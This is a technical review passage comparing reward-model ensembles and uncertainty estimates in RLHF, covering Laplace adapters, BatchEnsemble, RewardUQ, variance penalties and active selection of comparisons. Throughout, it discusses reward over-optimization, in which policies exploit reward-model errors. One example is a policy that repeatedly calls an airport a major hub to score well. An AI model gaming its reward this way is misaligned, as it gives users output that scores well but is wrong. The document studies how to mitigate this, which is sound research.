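Yang and colleagues trained 70-million-parameter reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Penalizing the Laplace variance improved best-of-n over a single ordinary reward model. An ensemble of adapters clearly beat the single model too, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member of the ensemble worked best. So one Gaussian around one solution did not capture everything useful, although some of the ensemble's benefit probably came from averaging.

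However, the combined method of Yang and colleagues discards the disagreement between members, because it treats their rewards as independent and uses the variance of their average. Suppose five members each have a Laplace variance of 0.2, and their rewards for a response have a variance of 0.5 across members. Treating the members as five equally likely models gives a total variance of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The combined method gives 0.2/5 = 0.04, and would give the same value if the five rewards were identical.

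Tests outside reward modelling are less favourable to the Laplace method. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make adapters Bayesian, testing Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions. The Laplace method gave inconsistent results across datasets, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than the other methods' did. When the models chose their own training questions in small batches, it did worse than the other Bayesian methods, perhaps because a few dozen examples give a poor estimate of H.

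Other methods that describe a single region often did better than an ensemble of ten separately trained adapters, and took less training. We would expect this if the ten adapters lay close together in one basin, but Samplawski and colleagues did not test whether they did. The results of all the methods also became more similar as the training set grew. On familiar questions, rescaling a single model's confidence did about as well as the more complex methods.

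### When cheap and full ensembles perform alike

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three ensembles built from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. If the backbone has M weights, a head L and an adapter A, an ensemble of k members needs

- k(M + L) weights for full copies,
- M + kL for separate heads on a shared backbone, and
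- M + kL + kA for adapters with separate heads.

Zhang and colleagues trained the shared backbone together with all the heads here, rather than freezing it. Adapters alone performed poorly on a model that had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the backbone and heads on one preference dataset, then the adapters and heads on a second. The adapter members thus separate late in training, which tends to reduce diversity.

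With three members each, all the ensembles beat a single reward model. In best-of-n, full copies and adapters did better than heads on a shared backbone. Zhang and colleagues could not load three full copies during reinforcement learning, where adapters again beat heads. But on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, their policies scored 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with heads, each with a margin of at least 0.10, so the ranges overlap. They also report a score of 4.16 for full copies on this test, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that they could not run full copies.

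Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They compared three full copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model with three heads on one jointly trained backbone, and used the lowest of the three rewards to train a policy. Both ensembles reduced over-optimization compared with a single model and reached similar gold rewards. However, each full copy trained for three epochs and the model with three heads for only one. They also took the minimum of raw rewards, so arbitrary offsets could have made one head determine most of the rankings for a prompt.

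It is tempting to conclude that full copies must be as alike as heads on a shared backbone. The two-layer linear model described earlier makes this plausible, since random heads there moved the backbones in different directions without adding any disagreement to the rewards. But performance is an insensitive measure of diversity. Suppose each of three members has errors with a standard deviation of 1, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ:

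| Correlation ρ | Error of the averaged reward | Typical spread across members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Lowering the correlation between members from 0.9 to 0.7 increases the spread by 73 percent but reduces the error of the average by only 7 percent. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, replacing one reward model with five full copies raised the win rate by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. If an ensemble that used less compute kept half of that gain, a small experiment could easily miss the difference.

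Similar performance therefore supports using the lower-compute ensemble when the goal is a better average reward, but it does not show whether either ensemble has the right spread. Neither team reports how much its full copies disagreed compared with the lower-compute members, which would have tested this directly.

### Four members that behave like one

Such a measurement can reveal that an ensemble exists in name only. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, examined a method that gives each member i its own rescaled version of a shared weight matrix:

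Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ).

The operation ∘ multiplies each entry of W by the corresponding entry of the matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ, so a member's own weights in a layer are just the vectors rᵢ and sᵢ. A four-member image classifier had 11.22 million weights in total, compared with 44.71 million for four separate networks.

Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, which is zero when all members predict the same probabilities. They compared BatchEnsemble with separate networks and with dropout at test time, where each "member" is one network with a different random set of activations switched off:

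| Test images | BatchEnsemble | Dropout | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Heavily corrupted | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| House numbers, absent from training | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was also no more accurate than a single network. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, its members almost never gave different answers, and training raised the cosine similarity between their weights from about 0.64 to close to 1. The starting figure is implied by the scaling factors' random initial values, which had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

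Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that rescaling can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings open to separate networks. This proof would be weak evidence without the measurements, because low-rank adapters have the same limitation and members with very different weights can compute the same function. The experiments used small image classifiers, and the method's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training. Reward models with adapters may behave quite differently. But the same check is easy to run on a reward model ensemble, since it needs only the members' centered rewards on familiar and unfamiliar text.

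### Four methods on ten base models

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of these methods on preference data, covering small heads, adapter ensembles, the Bayesian linear head and a form of dropout. The researchers started from six general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that their developer had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout need more computing resources to train, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

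They chose the settings for each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. They also trained on Skywork's public preference data (77,000 comparisons) and on the data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000), and tested everything on RewardBench.

The dropout method starts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is then implicit in how much more likely the trained policy is than the original one to write a response. Twenty random dropout masks before the final layer give 20 values of this reward. With an ordinary linear reward head v and dropout rate q, such masks would give a variance of

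q/(1 − q) × Σᵢ (vᵢhᵢ)².

This formula does not include the amount of training data, so training on a thousand times more comparisons would leave the variance unchanged if it produced the same weights, whereas a posterior would become narrower.

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals r ± βu for the two responses do not overlap. Let w be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, C₊ the share that it gets right with confidence, and C₋ the share that it gets wrong with confidence. The ranking score is

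C₊ / (w + α(1 − w)) − C₋ / ((1 − w) + αw), with α = 0.2.

With α = 0, the score would compare how often right and wrong predictions are confident, regardless of how many are right. With α = 1, it would be just C₊ − C₋. The value of 0.2 is a compromise, as these hypothetical models show:

| Model | Right, confident | Right, unsure | Wrong, confident | Wrong, unsure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
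| 80 percent accurate, no uncertainty | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 80 percent accurate, useful uncertainty | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.58 |
| 90 percent accurate, no uncertainty | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.62 |

Useful uncertainty raises the score at a given accuracy, but a more accurate model with no uncertainty can score higher. The score also depends on β, which the researchers set to 2 for the small heads and dropout and to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. The score therefore doesn't rank methods by how well they approximate a posterior.

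The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the small heads on UltraFeedback. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. Calibration was mostly reasonable, but the small heads' bounds became much less reliable on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. On general Qwen3 models, the two frozen-backbone methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Starting from a Skywork model helped the frozen-backbone methods most, making them more accurate and confident in more of their correct predictions. Since most earlier work had started from general language models, *RewardUQ* concludes that much of it could have done better with a backbone already tuned for rewards.

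The study includes no ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies, so it cannot show what its methods lose by sharing a backbone. It also trains no policies, because the researchers wanted to judge the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning.

The advantage of a reward-tuned backbone complicates the Bayesian interpretation. The Skywork models had been trained on about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. If that training made the backbone overvalue long answers, all 20 heads would inherit the error, and the Bayesian linear head would also take the same features as fixed. The spread then reflects uncertainty about how to weigh the features, but not about whether the earlier tuning produced the right ones. A developer could look for this missing uncertainty by training heads on reward-tuned backbones from different families, such as Gemma and Llama,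 and comparing the spread between backbones with the spread within each.

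## Using the spread to penalize rewards and choose comparisons

An ensemble gives each response several rewards, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a single score. The simplest choice is the mean of the members' rewards. More cautious rules lower the score where members disagree, so that a policy gains less from responses that only some members overrate. Developers who are still collecting labels can instead look for comparisons on which members disagree.

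### Five rules and two responses

Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt, and their rewards are already centered. Response A gets 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Response B gets 0.3, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2.

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 3.00 | B |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.30 | A |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 1.84 | 1.27 | A |
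| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 1.99 | 1.74 | A |
| Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | 2.00 | 2.35 | B |

The right choice depends on why one member gives B a low score. If B has a fault that the other four members miss, the median discards the only score that reflects it. But if the member is just badly trained, taking the minimum can give good responses low scores because of that member's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the minimum and found it worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

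The mean and median do not use the spread. A rule that picks the most uncertain comparison for labelling only needs the spread to rank comparisons correctly. The other rules weigh the spread against the mean, so its size matters. If the spread is wrong by a constant factor, tuning its coefficient can correct the error, but a coefficient taken from theory requires a spread of the right size. The minimum has no coefficient to tune. With five reward models, it acts like a noisy penalty of fixed strength, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

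### Five copies against a larger judge

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Each ensemble's five members were fine-tuned from the same Pythia language model on the same comparisons, which covered 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the random initialization of their reward heads and the order of their training data. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and later scored the results. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

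The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With ensemble members of 44 million parameters, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty each raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over single reward models, or about 75 percent when labels were flipped. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually began to fall under the mean but not under the other two rules.

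In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its gold score considerably. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

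During reinforcement learning with flipped labels, the variance across members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20 percent when it trained on the mean minus 0.1 times the variance. The penalty thus kept the policy among responses on which the members agreed.

Those responses could still be wrong. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly wrote that the airport was a major hub. Policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided the repetition, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city, when the real distance is under 20 miles. The policy was small and may not have learned the answer, but the penalty evidently did too little to discourage it from stating a distance.

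### How much averaging explains

The mean makes no use of disagreement, so comparing it with the variance penalty shows how much the penalty adds. The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which each rule's final response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's, with a quarter of the labels flipped:

| Method and member size | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 times the variance |
|---|---|---|
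| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

A rule no better than a single reward model would score 50. In best-of-n, averaging alone accounts for 68, 95 and 94 percent of the gain above 50, in order of increasing member size. In reinforcement learning, it accounts for only 9 and 47 percent. These shares are rough because the reinforcement learning results varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single reward model they were compared against.

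The contrast makes sense because reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The ensemble members' rewards differ more at that distance, so a penalty on their disagreement has more error to correct.

### Why human labels gave a less favourable result

Eisenstein and colleagues found that subtracting the standard deviation had little effect, and that policies could exploit errors that every ensemble member shared. Coste and colleagues got better results, partly because of several differences in design.

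The gold model both labelled the comparisons and judged the policies, so if it overrates long answers, a proxy that also overrates them counts as correct. Human raters can also have biases unrelated to response quality. Every ensemble member then learns the same bias, but a judge that was not trained on those labels may reveal it.

The artificial noise was also unusually harmless. The researchers flipped labels at random, so ensemble members had no consistent false pattern to learn. The original labels always favored the response with the higher gold score, and each label had a 25 percent chance of being flipped, however close the two scores were. Real raters disagree more about close pairs, and their mistakes can follow patterns.

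Training length may matter too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score and KL divergence as each policy trained, usually for 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy in mid-training may not yet have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so it may not yet exploit all the errors it could. The objection is weaker against the final result, because Coste and colleagues also trained some policies for 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty, and the gold scores with ensembles stayed close to their best.

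Coste and colleagues did not test an ensemble with separately pre-trained members, so their experiments cannot show how much better one would have done. Ahmed and colleagues also used a synthetic setup for their reinforcement learning test, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, so it doesn't show how well the rules would work with human labels either.

### Deriving the penalty from a distribution over rewards

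Coste and colleagues chose the variance coefficient by experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from the strength of the KL penalty. If reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Now suppose we know only a distribution over the reward of each response, with mean μ and variance σ². We need a single effective reward to put in place of r.

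One derivation treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal", after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward gives

r₊ = β log E[e^(r/β)].

The other derivation imagines an adversary who replaces our distribution over rewards with a worse one. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the two distributions, so it shifts probability towards low rewards only as far as the shift is worth the cost. The worst case is

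r₋ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

If a reward is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and β = 1, then r₊ is 0.43 and r₋ is −0.43, although the mean is zero. For a normal distribution, E[e^(tr)] = e^(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t to 1/β and then to −1/β gives

r₊ = μ + σ²/(2β) and r₋ = μ − σ²/(2β).

Both corrections are proportional to the variance but have opposite signs, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to be cautious. The first derivation raises the score of an uncertain response because the exponential gives extra weight to the chance that the response is excellent, while the second lowers the score because the adversary gives extra weight to the chance that it is bad.

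Maximizing expected reward minus the KL penalty involves no correction for uncertainty about the reward. That objective is linear in r, so averaging it over the posterior just replaces r with μ. If the ensemble's mean were the true posterior mean, a variance penalty could not have raised the expected gold score in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The penalty did raise it, which suggests that the ensemble's mean was too high for the responses that optimization found, and that this bias tended to be larger where members disagreed. A penalty can therefore be useful because it compensates for the ensemble's errors as a posterior.

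The other rules are special cases of the cautious formula. As β grows, r₋ approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble. For values of β in between, the normal approximation gives the variance penalty, with the variance multiplied by λ = 1/(2β).

That approximation is inaccurate when β is small. For response B with β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.46, but the normal approximation gives −5.1, far below any member's reward. Hahami and colleagues note this but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because five members give little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of √(2/4), or 71 percent, with five members.

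The formula also doesn't match the settings that worked in practice. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, it gives a λ of 50, a hundred times their value of 0.5. An ensemble that understated the variance would need a λ above 50, so that cannot explain the gap. The gap may arise because the adversary's β should differ from the β in the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity and acknowledge that they need not be.

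### A variance ten times too small

Suppose that the variances of A and B in the first example are correct, at 0.025 and 1.525, and that β = 0.5. The formula then subtracts exactly one times the variance. The last column shows how training changes the odds that the policy writes B rather than A, compared with the starting policy:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Odds of B against A multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
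| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.7 |
| Correct variance | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Variance understated tenfold | 2.00 | 2.35 | 2.0 |

The policy learns to avoid B when the variance is correct, but when the variance is a tenth of the correct value, training doubles the odds of B, almost as if there were no penalty. This error would affect a penalty on the standard deviation less, because a tenfold error in the variance is a 3.2-fold error in the standard deviation. But the plain ensemble in the earlier example of accuracy and formality had a tenth of the correct standard deviation, and so a hundredth of the correct variance.

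Multiplying λ by ten would fix a uniform tenfold error, but the bootstrapped ensemble's errors in the same example were not uniform. Multiplying λ by 100 would correct its penalty for formality but raise its penalty for accuracy from 0.05, which was already about right, to about 5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may partly compensate for poor calibration, but they consider calibration essential if λ comes from the formula.

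### Choosing two responses out of a hundred

The formula that rewards uncertainty is useful while a developer is still collecting labels. If an uncertain response turns out to be bad, its label corrects the reward model. In final training there would be no new label to make that correction, so the policy would keep producing the response.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested several ways to use uncertainty to choose comparisons. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule chose two to compare. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro acted as the rater and sampled its labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The researchers trained ten small reward heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features, regularizing each towards its random initial weights, and updated them after every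 32 labels.

The researchers compared four rules:

- **Passive** selection takes two random responses.
- **Boltzmann** selection uses a single reward model and favours responses with high rewards.
- **Infomax** takes the pair on which the members' preference probabilities vary most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** takes the favourite response of one randomly picked member, then picks members until one has a different favourite.

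To measure progress, they used the learned reward model to choose the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated rater then compared each choice with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing only about 3,000 labels to match the win rate that passive selection reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept requesting labels for responses whose rewards were uncertain but clearly not the highest.

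Double Thompson sampling needs a spread of roughly the right size. If the spread is too small compared with the differences between mean rewards, every ensemble member gives the highest reward to the same response, and the method explores little. If it is too large, the response each member scores highest is nearly random. The researchers tried three values for a setting that controls the heads' diversity and kept the best for each rule, so they tuned the spread for performance instead of deriving it from a prior.

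They also checked the spread with a joint log loss, which scores predictions of several labels together. Suppose a single reward model predicts 0.5 for a comparison, while two equally weighted ensemble members predict 0.2 and 0.8. Both average 0.5 for one label. If the true probability is 0.8, two independent raters will agree 68 percent of the time. The pair of members predicts this rate, while the single model predicts 50 percent. In the experiment, the ensemble and a single reward model had similar losses on individual labels, but the ensemble did much better on joint predictions. This is better evidence that the ensemble's uncertainty is useful than accuracy or ordinary calibration would be.

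### High rewards or high uncertainty

Some of the improvement over passive selection comes from comparing good responses. Best-of-100 has to distinguish between the best few responses, but two responses picked at random from the 100 are both in the top ten only 0.9 percent of the time. Boltzmann selection concentrates on the top responses without estimating uncertainty. The researchers found no better rule that used a single reward model, but double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels to reach high win rates.

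The difference between those two rules is therefore the best estimate of what uncertainty adds, though it is imperfect because double Thompson sampling used ten heads and Boltzmann selection used one. The similar losses on individual labels suggest that averaging the heads explained little of the gain, but a Boltzmann rule based on the mean of ten heads would have tested this directly.

The result is compatible with Gleave and Irving's failure to beat random selection. Their algorithm chose one of 16 existing comparisons at a time, while double Thompson sampling could choose from 4,950 pairs of responses to each prompt. They measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, for which a random sample is already a sensible training set. Double Thompson sampling was used to find the best response, and random pairs seldom help with that. It also compares responses to a single prompt, which avoids the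 arbitrary offsets that could affect Gleave and Irving's method.

Infomax closely resembles the variance rule that had failed for Gleave and Irving, so its early success suggests that a richer choice of pairs matters too. But the two experiments also used different backbones, ways of training the members and sources of labels, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

### When the best pair is a good response and a bad one

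Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection at building a preference dataset. They collected responses from 30 language models (0.5 to 671 billion parameters) to about 60,000 prompts. Twenty heads on a frozen Skywork reward model estimated rewards and their uncertainties, and a large Qwen3 model acted as the judge. The researchers then trained a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO on each finished dataset.

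Besides rules from earlier work, the study tested two new ones meant to select pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response from within its uncertainty bounds and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The study also included MaxMin, which has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst, without using the heads.

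The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points and the judge's average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The policy results are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward model results are from RewardBench 2.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
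| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| MaxMin | 11.1 | 31.8 | 4.93 | 1.61 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a weak training signal. The other rows support this, since the three rules with the widest quality gaps between paired responses gave the best policies. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 random ones.

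This result is odd in information terms, because if every ensemble member assigns a probability near 1 to a good response beating a bad one, the label adds very little information about the reward function. The comparison can still be useful for DPO, which learns from the contrast between the two texts. Choosing comparisons to train a policy is therefore a different task from choosing them to narrow the posterior, and infomax would not be the right rule for training a policy even if the posterior were perfect.

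The strong result for MaxMin suggests that most of the improvement comes from the quality gap rather than uncertainty. With the heads, the judge has to score only two responses per prompt instead of 30. But the Skywork backbone had already learned from millions of comparisons, so pairing the responses with the highest and lowest mean rewards might work about as well. Melikidze and colleagues do not report this control, so we can't tell how much the spread contributed.

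There are also reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, double reversed Thompson sampling improved the policy by 11.4 points on average and DeltaUCB by 10.1, still well ahead of random selection. But the reward model gains averaged only 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 for random selection. For the figures in the table, the researchers had tuned the settings separately for policies and reward models, which may explain some of the difference. Random selection was also much more competitive when they replaced DPO with either of two alternatives, provided the dataset was large.

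The two studies used different versions of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues picked an ensemble member and used its rewards for all 100 responses, so each draw was a complete reward function. Melikidze and colleagues drew each response's reward separately between its bounds. If two responses share an uncertain feature, a member's rewards for them rise or fall together. Separate draws lose this correlation and can produce a ranking that doesn't match any member's. This could have affected the result, although the small quality gap is the more obvious explanation.

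*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and policy continually as new choices arrive, rather than building a fixed dataset. It reports large savings in labels from combining an epistemic neural network, a selection rule based on information, and a small positive amount added to each reinforcement signal. The added amount is unrelated to uncertainty, so the total saving cannot be credited to the spread alone. Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh labels. In that setting, raters can correct an error that every member shares once the policy starts to exploit it.
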